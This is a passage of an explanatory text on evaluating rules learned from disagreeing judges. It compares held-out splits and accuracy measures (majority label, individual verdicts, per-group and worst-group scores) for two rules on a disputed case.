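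How the designer hides verdicts also matters. A random tenth of the data will usually contain judges and cases that also appear in the training set, so a learner can do well by remembering them. Hiding all of a judge's verdicts tests whether a rule extends to other people, and hiding all the verdicts on a case tests whether it extends to other situations. Law and colleagues ran a test similar to the second when they removed every comparison that involved one car. An exception for averted danger should pass both tests. But case B is the only case of that kind on record, so hiding it removes all the evidence for the exception, and no method can then recover it.

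### Measuring success without agreed answers

Machine-learning researchers often report accuracy against the majority label. The two-condition rule is perfectly accurate by that measure because it matches the majority on all three cases, but it contradicts all five members of group 1 on case B. Scoring against the majority label means treating those five verdicts as wrong in advance, so contradicting them doesn't lower the rule's accuracy.

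Other measures give a different picture of the same two rules:

| Measure | Two-condition rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label on each case | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| All individual verdicts | 30 of 36 (83%) | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Group 1's verdicts | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Group 2's verdicts | 21 of 21 (100%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Average of the two groups | 80% | 80% |
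| Group with the lower accuracy | 60% | 67% |

The two-condition rule is better if every verdict counts equally. The rules tie if each *group* counts equally, and the consent rule is better if the aim is to do as well as possible for the group that fares worse. The judges and the rules are the same in all these rows. Choosing a measure means deciding whose disagreement counts as failure, and this choice, like the choice of penalty, can change which rule is favoured on case B.

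The 83% score for individual verdicts is the highest possible for a rule set that gives every judge the same answer, because six verdicts must then remain uncovered. A score well below this limit suggests a missing exception. Once a score reaches the limit, it can be improved only through better descriptions, information about the judges, or an output that can express a split.

Easy cases can hide the problem even when the designer counts individual verdicts. Suppose the test includes twenty more cases like C, on which all twelve judges say "not wrong". The two-condition rule's accuracy rises to 98% overall and to 95% for group 1, although it still contradicts all five of that group's verdicts on case B. Reporting disputed cases separately prevents this by showing that, on case B, the rule matches none of group 1's verdicts and all of group 2's.

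Group figures can also hide differences between individuals. The consent rule matches 93% of group 1's verdicts but contradicts the dissenter, a member of that group, on case A. Listing the rule's accuracy for each judge would reveal this and show whom to ask again.

A program that reports how the judges split is naturally scored by the distance between the predicted and actual shares. The two-condition rule implies that no judge considers the disclosure in case B wrong, which is off by 42 percentage points. A program that predicts 42% has no error on that case, even if it can't identify which judges object. Its score would be the same whether the five objections came from a united group or from five people who had each misread the question.
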